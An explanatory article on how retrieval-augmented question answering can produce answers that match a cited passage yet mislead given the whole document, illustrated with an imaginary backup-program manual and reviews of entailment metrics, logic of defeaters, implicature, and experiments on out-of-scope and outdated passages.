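# Answers Supported by a Passage but Misleading Given the Whole Document

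## How an accurate passage can produce a misleading answer

Many AI systems answer questions from documents, such as a company's manuals or a hospital's guidelines. The system searches the documents for a relevant passage, and a language model writes an answer from that passage and cites it. The answer can repeat the passage accurately and still mislead, because the passage was withdrawn on a later page, was quoted as a mistake, or applies only to certain cases. We can call this a lost-context error. Because the cited passage exists and the answer matches it, a reader can detect the error only by reading the rest of the document.

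### From a document to a cited answer

Systems that answer questions from documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model's training doesn't cover private files or later events, so engineers connect the model to a searchable collection that they can update. Software prepares this collection before anyone asks a question, starting by cutting each document into passages called chunks. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a chunk is usually no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, the part of its platform that holds searchable files, defaults to chunks of at most 800 tokens, or about two printed pages, with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring chunks.

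An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way and looks for the chunks with the closest numbers. Often it also runs a keyword search and uses another model to re-rank the results. It adds the best chunks to the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer. In the basic design, the model receives nothing else from the document.

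*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two problems with splitting documents into chunks. Fixed-length windows cut the text in mid-thought, and a chunk's embedding normally reflects only that chunk, not the pages around it. Anthropic gives the example of a chunk from a financial filing that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The chunk doesn't identify the company or the quarter. A reader can see that this chunk is incomplete, which makes it less dangerous than a passage that looks complete.

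Some newer systems use agentic RAG, in which the language model decides what to search for and when to stop, so it can go back and open more of a document if it detects that something is missing. For collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, Anthropic suggests skipping retrieval and putting everything in the prompt. The model then has the whole document, but it may still answer from a single sentence.

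RAG does not produce citations unless developers add a mechanism for them, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve evidence before the model writes, and 18% look for sources afterwards. The citations pointed to a whole document in 43% of the studies, to a paragraph in 40% and to a sentence in 12%. Anthropic's *Citations*, a commercial feature for developers, splits a text document into sentences and can link a claim in the response to the exact words that support it and their position in the file. A reader can confirm in seconds that the cited sentence exists, but it may still be the wrong sentence to rely on.

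### Entailment and faithfulness

Most ways of checking an answer against its source rest on the idea of entailment. In logic, a text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. Language researchers use a looser version. For a 2005 competition, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini counted a text as entailing a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically infer the hypothesis. In an example from their paper in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. The texts were typically one sentence long. Annotators replaced pronouns with names so that each text could stand alone, and they ignored tense because the text and hypothesis might come from different dates. These choices were sensible for a competition,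 but they removed some of the ways a sentence depends on its surroundings from the task.

A natural language inference (NLI) model makes this judgement automatically by labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, usually with a probability for each label. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) supplied the data that made neural networks competitive at the task. Crowd workers produced its 570,152 pairs by writing new sentences in response to photo captions. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." A caption about an older and a younger man smiling is neutral towards the claim that two men are laughing at cats, because it neither supports nor rules out that claim. The captions averaged 14.1 tokens, but developers have since applied such models to much longer texts.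 One method compares a claim with every sentence of a document and keeps the best match, as *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) did for summaries.

Faithfulness, or groundedness, is the degree to which the source text supports an answer, whether or not that text is true. The software package Ragas offers a typical measure. According to Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a checker identifies all the claims in the answer, tests whether each one follows from the retrieved context, and computes:

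faithfulness = claims that the retrieved context supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* contains the same measure, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) expressly excludes outside knowledge from its definition. This narrowness is useful because it lets a tester grade an answer without first establishing the truth about backup software or kidney disease. But the retrieved context is only part of the document. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a test for unfaithful content also covers factual errors in question answering, assuming the context is accurate. Even then, a lost-context error can occur, because a passage that is correct where it appears in the document can lead to a wrong answer when the system leaves out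 the text around it.

Readers also need to know what a score counts. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for answers written from retrieved passages, and 0.978 for answers written without any. The scoring tool counted a claim as faithful unless the context contradicted it, which an empty context cannot do.

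### One manual, four errors

An answer has passage-level support if the cited or retrieved passage, read alone, entails it. It has document-level support if a careful reader of the whole document would still accept it. A lost-context error is an answer that has passage-level support but not document-level support.

The manual for Tern, an imaginary backup program, illustrates four ways an accurate passage can produce a misleading answer. It has eight numbered sections, each a single sentence.

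1. The Recover menu restores deleted files.
2. A customer's staff handbook contained the following advice, which nobody should follow.
3. "The best place for the master password is a text file on the desktop."
4. The next instruction is only for computers whose disk a technician has just replaced.
5. To clear error 12, erase the disk and run a full restore.
6. Section 1 is obsolete: Tern no longer has a Recover menu, and users now restore files from the Tern website.
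7. From here on, this manual describes the Business edition only.
8. Tern encrypts every copy before the copy leaves the computer.

Suppose that the system retrieves one section for each question.

| Passage | Question | Answer the passage supports | Answer the whole manual supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, obsolete according to section 6 | How do I get a deleted file back? | Use the Recover menu. | Restore it from the Tern website. The Recover menu no longer exists. |
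| Section 3, a quoted example of what not to do | Where should I keep the master password? | In a text file on the desktop. | Not in a text file on the desktop. The manual names no better place. |
| Section 5, valid only under the condition in section 4 | How do I clear error 12? | Erase the disk and run a full restore. | If a technician has just replaced the disk, erase it and run a full restore. The manual has no instruction for other computers. |
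| Section 8, under the scope clause in section 7 | Does Tern encrypt its copies? | Yes, every copy. | In the Business edition, yes. The manual has no information on other editions. |

The answer about error 12 could do the most harm. A user whose disk is fine would erase it by following an instruction that the model copied word for word. Section 5 supports both of the answer's claims, that the user should erase the disk and that the user should run a full restore, so the answer also gets the maximum Ragas score of 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

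In three of the four cases, the whole manual supports a less definite answer than the passage alone does. A correct answer about the password, the error code or encryption has to state that the manual leaves part of the question open, and a system built to be helpful may be less likely to include that.

The missing text is harder to find in some cases than in others. Sections 2 and 4 come directly before the passages they govern, so a longer chunk or a larger overlap would often include them. Tern's whole manual would fit into one 800-token chunk, but in a real manual the scope clause in section 7 might govern two hundred pages, and most chunks from those pages would not contain it. Searching by similarity does not help much either, because a sentence about the Business edition has little in common with a question about encryption. The obsolescence notice is easier to find because it mentions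 restoring files. If it read only "Section 1 is obsolete", a search about deleted files would probably miss it.

### Errors that look similar

Fabrication is the most familiar failure of language models. If the system answered that Tern keeps its copies for ninety days, no section of the manual would support the answer. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic error. Its example is a summary that gives a toll of at least seven dead in an earthquake in Italy, though that toll appears nowhere in the original news story.

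A misquotation misreports its source. An answer that Tern encrypts copies after they leave the computer would misquote section 8. The earthquake summary similarly places the earthquake in central Italy instead of the north. Huang and colleagues call this kind of contradiction an intrinsic error.

A citation can also point to a source that does not contain the claim, though the claim may be true and may appear in another document. Tang and colleagues warn that a model may answer from memory and then attach a fitting source, so an accurate citation does not prove that the model used the passage. Anyone who opens the source can see when the claim is missing, and comparing the answer with the passage also reveals fabrication and misquotation. That comparison does not reveal a lost-context error, because the answer and the passage agree.

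Passage-level and document-level support also agree when the source itself is false. Suppose Tern's manual says that the Business edition encrypts every copy, but the programmers never built the encryption. An answer that repeats the claim would have both kinds of support and still be untrue. Reading the rest of the manual would not reveal the error, and someone would have to test the software. With a lost-context error, the document already contains the correction or the limit.

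Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *MisleadQA*. The text that a model receives must be true, and it must also apply to the entity, time or place in the question. If someone asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, a sentence with the figure for 1 January 2016 is true but out of scope, while a sentence that assigns the 2016 figure to 2015 is false. Both lead to the same wrong answer. The out-of-scope sentences in *MisleadQA* state their dates, so a model that checks the dates could reject them, but section 8 of the Tern manual contains no indication of its limit, and a model that receives only that section cannot discover it.

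### What different studies can measure

How common are errors caused by lost context? Do developers' automatic checks catch them? And what should a standard for grounded answers require if support from a passage is not enough?

Different kinds of study give different answers because each observes a different part of the process. Tang and colleagues make the general point that a test's annotations determine which errors it can detect. For example, if an answer leaves out important context, a test that records only whether the final answer was right cannot show whether the search failed to retrieve that context or the model ignored it.

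Experimenters choose the passage the model sees, so they can measure how often the model goes wrong with such a passage, but not how often a search engine in daily use would return one. Annotators who compare finished answers with the full documents come closer to a real frequency, although their count depends on the categories in their instructions, and lost context may fall under a broader heading. Auditors of a deployed product see what its users see, but usually not the passages behind an answer, which makes it hard to tell lost context from invention. Researchers who test the checkers start with errors that have already been collected or constructed, so they learn what share a checker catches but not how common those errors are elsewhere.

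The choice of standard depends partly on cost. Having a model read an entire manual for every question is expensive, and that is easier to justify when the model is about to tell someone to erase a disk than when it is giving the name of a menu.

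## Why support from a part does not guarantee support from the whole

In classical logic, a lost-context error looks impossible. Suppose that the authors of a document assert a sentence, and that this sentence entails an answer. Then the document entails the answer too, and no other page can change that. Logicians call this property monotony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines it as follows:

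If Σ ⊨ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊨ φ.

If a set of premises Σ entails a conclusion φ, then Σ combined with any further premises Σ′ also entails φ. If Σ is the retrieved passage and Σ′ is the rest of the document, an answer that follows from the passage also follows from the whole document, so checking the answer against the passage would be enough.

The argument fails because monotonicity applies to premises, but a search engine retrieves words. Before the words can serve as a premise, someone has to establish what they refer to and that the authors assert them and still stand by them. Even then, a true premise can give the reader a false impression.

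### Four ways the rest of a document can matter

A passage may state something that the document's authors never asserted. A sentence keeps its ordinary meaning inside a quotation, a hypothesis or a list of common mistakes, but the writer does not vouch for it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a long conditional that ends "then the queen is English and therefore brave." Someone who utters the whole conditional has not claimed that the queen is English, but the second half on its own is a complete sentence that does make that claim.

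Authors can also assert something and later withdraw it. If the original statement and the correction both count as premises, they contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion. One cautious repair is to form the largest consistent sets of statements and accept only what all of them entail. For the Tern manual, one such set would keep the section on the Recover menu, and another would keep the notice that the menu no longer exists. The method would not settle whether the menu still exists, although any reader can see that the notice is meant to replace the earlier section.

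Readers resolve such conflicts with rules of priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several, such as the legal principle that a later law prevails over an earlier one and the principle that specific information overrides general information. By the second principle, a penguin probably doesn't fly, because penguins usually don't, even though birds usually do. To apply these rules, a system needs both statements and some indication of their order or rank. A single chunk may contain neither the competing statement nor a date.

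Sometimes a passage means something different once the missing text is restored. In *Logic and Conversation*, H. P. Grice (1975) uses the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice." A listener who knows English but not the context cannot tell who "he" is, when the remark applies, or whether it concerns a bad habit or a workshop tool. A scope clause or a definition can likewise determine what a sentence in a document means. Under the clause that limits part of the manual to the Business edition, "Tern encrypts every copy" applies only to that edition. A reader who sees only the chunk would take it as a broader statement, which was never among the premises.

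*Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works, gives the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", a short claim that has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population, the period, the measure and the version of the data. Some fact-checking software rewrites claims so that they can stand alone, but the survey notes that this resolves references without settling the scope. A chunk could therefore have every pronoun replaced with a name and still lack an important limit on its scope.

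Finally, an answer can be true and still lead the reader to a false conclusion. A report on a drug trial might contain the sentence "Seventy per cent of the patients who took the drug improved" and add on the next page that seventy per cent of the patients on a placebo improved too. The report asserts the first sentence, means it literally, and never withdraws it. Entailment is monotonic, so the whole report still entails the sentence. But a patient who asks whether the drug works and gets only that sentence will probably conclude that it does.

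A careful reader of the trial report would accept the sentence as true but still reject it as an answer to the patient's question. A test of document-level support therefore has to check more than whether the document entails the answer.

### Rebutting and undercutting text

Much everyday reasoning is not deductive. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes conclusions that are reasonable given the information available but that further information can force a person to give up. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia overturns that conclusion without casting doubt on the earlier sightings. This cannot happen with a deductive argument, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

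The step from a passage to an answer is defeasible, meaning that more information can undermine the answer without changing what the passage says. If a manual contains the words "erase the disk", that is a reason to think its authors recommend erasing the disk. A reader who then finds that the previous section limits this instruction to faulty disks should drop that conclusion for a computer whose disk is fine, while remaining certain that the words are there.

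Pollock calls information that forces such a retreat a defeater, and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his report rebuts the belief that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. If Simon, who is reliable, then warns that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's report is no longer a good reason to believe anything about swans. Simon has given no evidence that all swans are white, and Herbert may still be right by accident.

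Both kinds occur in documents, sometimes in one sentence. Tern's notice begins "Section 1 is obsolete", which undercuts the instruction to use the Recover menu. The rest of the sentence rebuts the instruction by stating that Tern no longer has such a menu. From the first part alone, a reader would not know whether the menu had been removed or only renamed. The clause about the Business edition only undercuts, because it gives no reason to think that other editions leave their copies unencrypted.

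If the system finds rebutting text, it can usually give a different answer, or at least a "no", but if it finds undercutting text, it may have to report that the document does not settle the question.

The difference also affects automatic checks. An NLI model's contradiction label fits rebutting text well. But "Section 1 is obsolete" does not contradict the statement that the Recover menu restores files, so the correct label for the pair is neutral, the same label a model would give a sentence about printer settings. A search for contradictions could therefore check every sentence in the manual and still miss the notice.

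A defeater can itself be defeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a rebutting defeater as a prima facie reason to believe the opposite, which means it counts only if nothing else defeats it. In Pollock's example, once Simon has discredited Herbert, the original conclusion about white swans stands again. Likewise, a third notice in the manual might tell readers to ignore the second because the publisher issued it by mistake. A system that stopped at the first correction would then give the wrong answer.

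Sometimes two pieces of evidence conflict and neither outweighs the other. Pollock imagines two equally reliable people coming into a windowless room, one saying that it is raining and the other that it is not. The sensible response is to form no belief about whether it is raining. If a document gives two figures for the same quantity and nothing indicates which is current, a grounded answer should report both.

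### Implicature and half-truths

Other text can remove support for an answer by acting as a defeater. The drug trial is a different problem. Nothing in the report defeats the sentence about the patients who improved, but a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Grice observes that conversation is usually cooperative and that people expect each contribution to suit its purpose. Under one of his maxims, the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. He compares this to repairing a car, where a mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

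Because listeners assume that speakers follow such maxims, they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice's term for what a speaker implies in this way is "implicature." For example, "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "Indeed, all do." In the trial report, the placebo result similarly stops readers from inferring that the drug caused the improvement. If a system extracts only the first sentence, readers don't see the placebo result and make that inference.

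Grice notes that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim may mislead. An answer can violate his maxim of quantity by saying too little, but one that repeated every qualification in a long manual would violate it by saying too much, and few people would read it. Omitted text matters if it would change the reader's conclusion. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out such text.

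Implicature also explains why a full answer about Tern's encryption has to mention that the manual has no information on other editions. On its own, the answer "In the Business edition, yes" may suggest that the other editions don't encrypt, a claim the manual does not support.

Philosophers usually separate misleading from lying. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive, such as falsely claiming to be an expert on statistics. A deliberately misleading speaker uses a true statement for the same purpose, such as mentioning an appearance on a United Nations statistics panel. Faithfulness checks examine what an answer states, so they are better suited to catching false claims than true ones that mislead.

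People disagree about how much the distinction between lying and misleading matters morally. Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, reports that many people consider misleading preferable to lying and that others think this preference is deeply misguided, though all sides accept that the distinction exists. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, rejects the distinction, arguing that there are no conceptual, empirical or moral reasons to draw it. For the patient, the practical result is similar, since a true sentence and a false one can produce the same mistaken belief about the drug.

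Both of Saul's definitions require an intention, and it is far from clear that a question-answering system has one. Heidenreich (2016) reviews formal definitions in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* and finds that most philosophers also require an intention for deception, although some disagree. Heidenreich reports Thomas Carson's view that a half-truth is a kind of deception in which a true statement serves as evidence, and treats withholding information separately. In the review's examples, an estate agent might praise a shining floor so that a customer infers high quality, or keep quiet about noisy neighbours. The answer about the trial is closer to the remark about the floor, because it supplies the evidence for the mistaken conclusion.

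For judging answers, a definition of "misleading" that doesn't depend on intention is more useful, because an evaluator can apply it without deciding what, if anything, a language model intends. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, count content as misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported.

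### Defining support from the whole document

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines support relative to the whole source document. Its definitions are for summaries, but the same conditions can apply to answers. In the table, D is the document, s is the sentence being examined, E is outside knowledge of the world, and ¬s means that s is false.

| Label | Condition |
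|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s does not meet the second condition above |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Fabricated | D entails neither s nor ¬s, and D together with E does not entail s |
| Out-Dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D together with E does |

The label Out-Dependent applies when, for example, a golf article mentions Jack Nicklaus's green jackets and a summary credits him with Masters victories. To connect the two, a reader needs to know that Masters winners receive a green jacket. Two other labels cover sentences without factual content and sentences whose possible readings would receive different labels.

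Ding and colleagues count knowledge of language, including how people use it in context, as part of the document and not as outside knowledge. This lets an annotator use an ordinary understanding of words like "obsolete". It also means that the annotator does much of the difficult work before applying the definitions, when deciding what the document's authors are asserting.

In the example of the obsolete Recover menu, if the later notice takes precedence, the document entails that the menu is gone, and the old instruction is Contradicting. If both sections count as premises, the document entails both the instruction and its denial, so the instruction qualifies for opposite labels. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents from their dataset, which avoids the problem but may also remove documents that contain both an old statement and its correction.

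The password advice would also be Contradicting, because the manual tells readers not to follow it. The annotation guidelines, however, borrow a convention from academic reading that treats quotations with clear sources as reliable and lets a summary state their contents with confidence. This suits a news story quoting an official, but an annotator who applied it mechanically to a named company's bad advice would accept the answer that the manual warns against.

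For error 12, the answer in effect claims that erasing the disk is the right remedy on any computer. The manual supports this only after a technician has replaced the disk, and does not deny it for other computers, so the label is Fabricated. Ding and colleagues likewise tell LLM judges that they should consider this label when a sentence is stronger or more certain than the document. The verdict is right, though "Fabricated" is an odd name for an answer copied verbatim from the manual.

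"Tern encrypts every copy" is Ambiguous because it is Explicitly-Supported if "Tern" means the Business edition and Fabricated if it means all editions. The user's question may settle which reading is relevant, but the definitions compare a sentence only with a document and leave out the question.

The sentence about the drug trial receives the best label, Explicitly-Supported, because it appears in the report and the authors endorse it. If read carefully, the definitions are enough to identify answers that go beyond what the authors assert, but not half-truths, because they include no condition about what a reader will infer.

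### Sound claims that still mislead

Stricter logic does not solve this problem. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to translate claims into formulas, then run software to test whether the formulas follow from verified premises. Chan and colleagues object that a claim can pass this test and still mislead. Soundness depends only on what the claim means, not on what people take from it. Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on the methods they survey, but consider it less serious for arithmetic. They report that one system for checking financial claims accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

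In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the only verified premise is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will rise by 10%. From that conclusion, most people would infer that other countries might face higher tariffs, but there is no evidence for this. In another example, the system derives that French tariffs will rise if interest rates do not fall. Readers tend to infer that lower rates would prevent the increase.

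These sentences are rather artificial, and a model answering from a passage has little reason to produce them. Chan and colleagues say their main concern is a checker that approves such a claim. The examples show that a logically perfect checker can approve a misleading answer, which is enough for their argument.

Kekatos and colleagues also warn that claim decomposition, the first step in a Ragas faithfulness score, may lose an implicature even when it preserves truth. This can happen with an example from Chan and colleagues, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading. But splitting it produces one statement about the fight and another about the decision, and both are true. Neither statement contains the false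 suggestion, so the sentence would get the maximum score.

Splitting a claim can also change its literal meaning. A careless split of "If a technician has just replaced the disk, erase it" would produce an unconditional instruction to erase the disk, which the original does not contain. In the works they surveyed, Kekatos and colleagues found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves even its truth.

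Chan and colleagues propose a method called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions people are likely to draw from a claim, the system tests each one, and the claim's score depends on the proportion that pass. For the drug trial, the list might include "The drug works better than a placebo", which the full report would not support.

The authors report no experiment testing the proposal, and it has a problem that they raise against a different remedy. People draw many harmless inferences that do not follow logically. For example, "The Fed may raise interest rates" suggests that it may not, but does not logically imply it. Claim expansion would therefore lower the statement's score, even if the source used the same words. The authors also acknowledge that the model may invent irrelevant inferences.

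Expansion would still need the whole document, because the sentence about encryption, read alone, seems to confirm the inference that every edition of Tern encrypts its copies. Kekatos and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a genuine quotation presented without its qualifying sentence, or a real statistic applied to the wrong population. The quotation and the statistic are unaltered, so a checker has to examine how the claim, the evidence and the context relate to each other.

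These arguments do not show how common such errors are. One notice that a passage is obsolete is enough to defeat an answer, but we cannot deduce how many documents contain such a notice or how often a search returns the old passage without it. The Gray Zone labels do not measure how common these errors are either, because they do not separate lost context from ordinary invention and misreading. Ding and colleagues classed about 15% of 2,044 summary sentences as Contradicting or Fabricated, and those two labels include all three kinds of error.

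## Experiments that give models true but inapplicable text

Controlled experiments measure how easily true but inapplicable text misleads a model once the model has received it.

### A true sentence about the wrong date

Wang and colleagues compared true text that does not apply to a question with false text that seems to. Their 959 multiple-choice questions come from American minimum-wage records, from a collection of questions whose answers depend on time or place, and from Wikipedia pages about different things that share a name. One question asks for Nebraska's basic minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The researchers wrote three short contexts for it:

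- The correct context gives $4.25 for 1 January 1997.
- The out-of-scope context gives $5.15 for 1 January 1998, which is also true.
- The false context gives $5.15 for 1 January 1997.

The out-of-scope and false contexts therefore support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure. A model can also choose one of two other wrong wages or "Insufficient information". In an audit of 150 questions, two annotators independently approved all but one.

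Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, first answered every question without any context. For each model, the researchers kept the questions it got right, so that a later switch to the lure would reflect the text and not simple ignorance. They then calculated a lure rate for each model m and each misleading context t:

LR(m, t) = (1 ÷ |B|) × Σ 1[ô(i, t) = ℓ(i)], summed over every question i in B

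B is the set of questions the model answered correctly without context, and |B| is its size. ô(i, t) is the model's answer to question i after reading t, and ℓ(i) is the lure. The bracketed expression is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 388 questions correctly without context and switched to the lure on 71 of them after reading only the out-of-scope context, so its lure rate was 71 ÷ 388, or 18.3%.

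On average, the models chose the lure on 29.3% of questions when given only the out-of-scope context, and on 75.4% when given only the false context. OLMo-2-13B raised the out-of-scope average considerably, with a rate of 72.8%. The other five models averaged 20.6%.

Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The researchers checked this on 200 questions by rearranging the options and keeping only the questions that a model got right in all three arrangements. On those questions, the lure rates fell to 17.6% for out-of-scope text and 57.9% for false text. Models seem to resist inapplicable text better when they know the answer well. A model reading a company's private manual has no such knowledge, so it may be easier to mislead than the models in this test.

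The lure rate also varied with the kind of mismatch. It was 73.6% when the out-of-scope text was about a different thing with the same name. In one of these questions, the correct context gives the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, and the out-of-scope context gives the population of Adams Township in Coshocton County. The rate was only 7.6% for one group of questions about places. The groups come from different sources, so the type of mismatch may not fully explain the difference. The same-name result may still be relevant to a product like Tern, whose editions also share a name.

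When the researchers added the correct context, the lure rate fell to 0.9% with out-of-scope text and 21.0% with false text. The rate for false text was 38.1% when it came before the correct context and 3.9% when it came after. A system that also retrieves the right passage will therefore rarely be misled by true text about the wrong case. But sometimes the document contains no right passage. For example, Tern's manual has no information on whether the other editions encrypt their copies, so the system has to recognise that the passage it found does not apply.

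### Recognising a mismatch and acting on it

In a separate test on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each context applied to the entity, time and place in the question. The models rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope contexts, although each one stated its scope. Gemma-3-12B rejected 194 of the 200, while Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the test, rejected 91.

Models were lured less often when they recognised that the text didn't apply, but it still happened. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without context, the lure rate was 66.1% where it judged the out-of-scope text applicable and 20.3% where it judged the text inapplicable. The models judged the text and answered the questions in separate requests, so the researchers can't tell whether a model noticed the problem while answering.

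They also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to use only evidence that applied to the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question, and not to correct that evidence from memory. If applicable evidence was missing or contradictory, the models were to choose "Insufficient information". The table gives average results in per cent. The small remainder in each case went to the other two wrong options.

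| Context | Ordinary prompt: correct / lure / insufficient | Stricter prompt: correct / lure / insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8 / 29.3 / 12.2 | 7.0 / 15.1 / 77.9 |
| False only | 17.9 / 75.4 / 6.4 | 13.9 / 69.4 / 13.2 |
| Correct only | 98.7 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 91.3 / 3.1 / 0.8 |
| Correct and out-of-scope | 98.8 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 93.8 / 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Correct and false | 77.1 / 21.0 / 1.7 | 42.3 / 12.6 / 44.5 |

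With out-of-scope text alone, the stricter prompt roughly halved the lure rate. OLMo-2-13B again distorts the average, because it still chose the lure on 62.6% of questions. The rate for the other five models fell from 20.6% to 5.5%.

Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, but those answers came from the models' memory, not from the text they were given. If a system is supposed to answer only from its documents, "Insufficient information" is the right response. However, the models also give fewer correct answers when the correct context is present, which is a failure. Qwen3-8B, for example, got only 77.9% right with the correct context and nothing else. The lure rate alone does not show this, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together.

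*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that telling models to follow the document made them more likely to abandon a correct answer for an obsolete one. An instruction to stay faithful to the source can therefore increase lost-context errors unless it also requires the model to check that the source applies.

### Passages that don't state their limits

Chunks from real documents often lack the dates, places and names that were stated in the contexts in Wang and colleagues' experiment. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) split a long document with many tables into chunks of 800 characters, and 67.4% of the chunks containing numbers gave no unit of measurement. About 28% could not be matched to a financial year at any chunk size, because the document stated the year once for a table that ran over many pages.

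Such a chunk contains no mismatch for a model to detect. The false context about Nebraska also contained no sign that $5.15 was the wrong wage for the date. The 75.4% lure rate for false text may therefore be a better guide to chunks without a scope than the 29.3% rate for true text. This is only an analogy, since the false context named the right date and a bare chunk names none, and Wang and colleagues did not test bare chunks. They say that their experiment may understate the problem for this reason.

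*Stale-Document Poisoning* also suggests that explicit limits help. Changing only the dates had a modest effect on models' answers, but the answers changed sharply when the evidence stated the limit of its validity. A notice such as "valid until March 2025" leaves the model less to work out than a publication date does, because an old document may still be correct.

Another reason for caution is that the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had 8 to 32 billion parameters and had to reply with a single letter, without extended reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and usually reason before they answer, so they may well detect more mismatches, at least when the text states its scope.

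### Outdated text

Obsolete passages are easier to study on a large scale because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Software found sentences that had changed, a small language model filtered out changes that affected only the wording, and a larger model wrote 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The researchers also built a search engine containing current and old versions of the articles, and used 10,000 of the questions for their tests.

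Ordinary keyword search returned outdated answers about as often as current ones. Its first five results included a document with the current answer for 87.1% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88.4%. A sentence and its replacement use nearly the same words, so a search that finds one tends to find the other. When the researchers made the search engine rank older documents lower, the outdated figure fell to 49.5%, but the current figure also fell, to 70.2%.

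To measure the effect on answers, Ouyang and colleagues gave each model a passage with the current answer and some related passages without it, then added one outdated passage. The table shows the results with two related passages, as graded by a language model. "Misleading" includes all incorrect answers, and in the remaining cases the model said it was unsure.

| Model | Correct, without and with the outdated passage | Misleading, without and with the outdated passage |
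|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% → 80.8% | 4.3% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% → 68.5% | 4.9% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% → 53.7% | 4.1% → 19.9% |

The models made these errors even though the prompt gave the current date, the date of each document's last change, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Sorting the passages by date did not solve the problem either. The largest model answered 88.0% correctly with the newest passage first, compared with 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest passage first, answering 61.7% correctly, compared with 40.8% with the newest first.

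These losses seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that true but inapplicable text does almost no harm once the correct text is present. The results probably differ because the passages are written differently. The sentence about Nebraska includes "On January 1, 1998", so it doesn't contradict a sentence giving a different wage for 1997. Old and new versions of a Wikipedia article give contradictory answers, and the model has to choose between them using the date attached to each document. For the model, this resembles the combination of correct and false text, which produced a lure rate of 21.0%.

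Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell current passages from outdated ones. Llama 3.1 70B gave misleading answers 4.2% of the time when it classified both passages correctly and 72.7% of the time when it classified both wrongly. As with the minimum wages, recognising the outdated passage did not always prevent a misleading answer. When the model did so but failed to recognise the current passage as current, 35.9% of its answers were still misleading.

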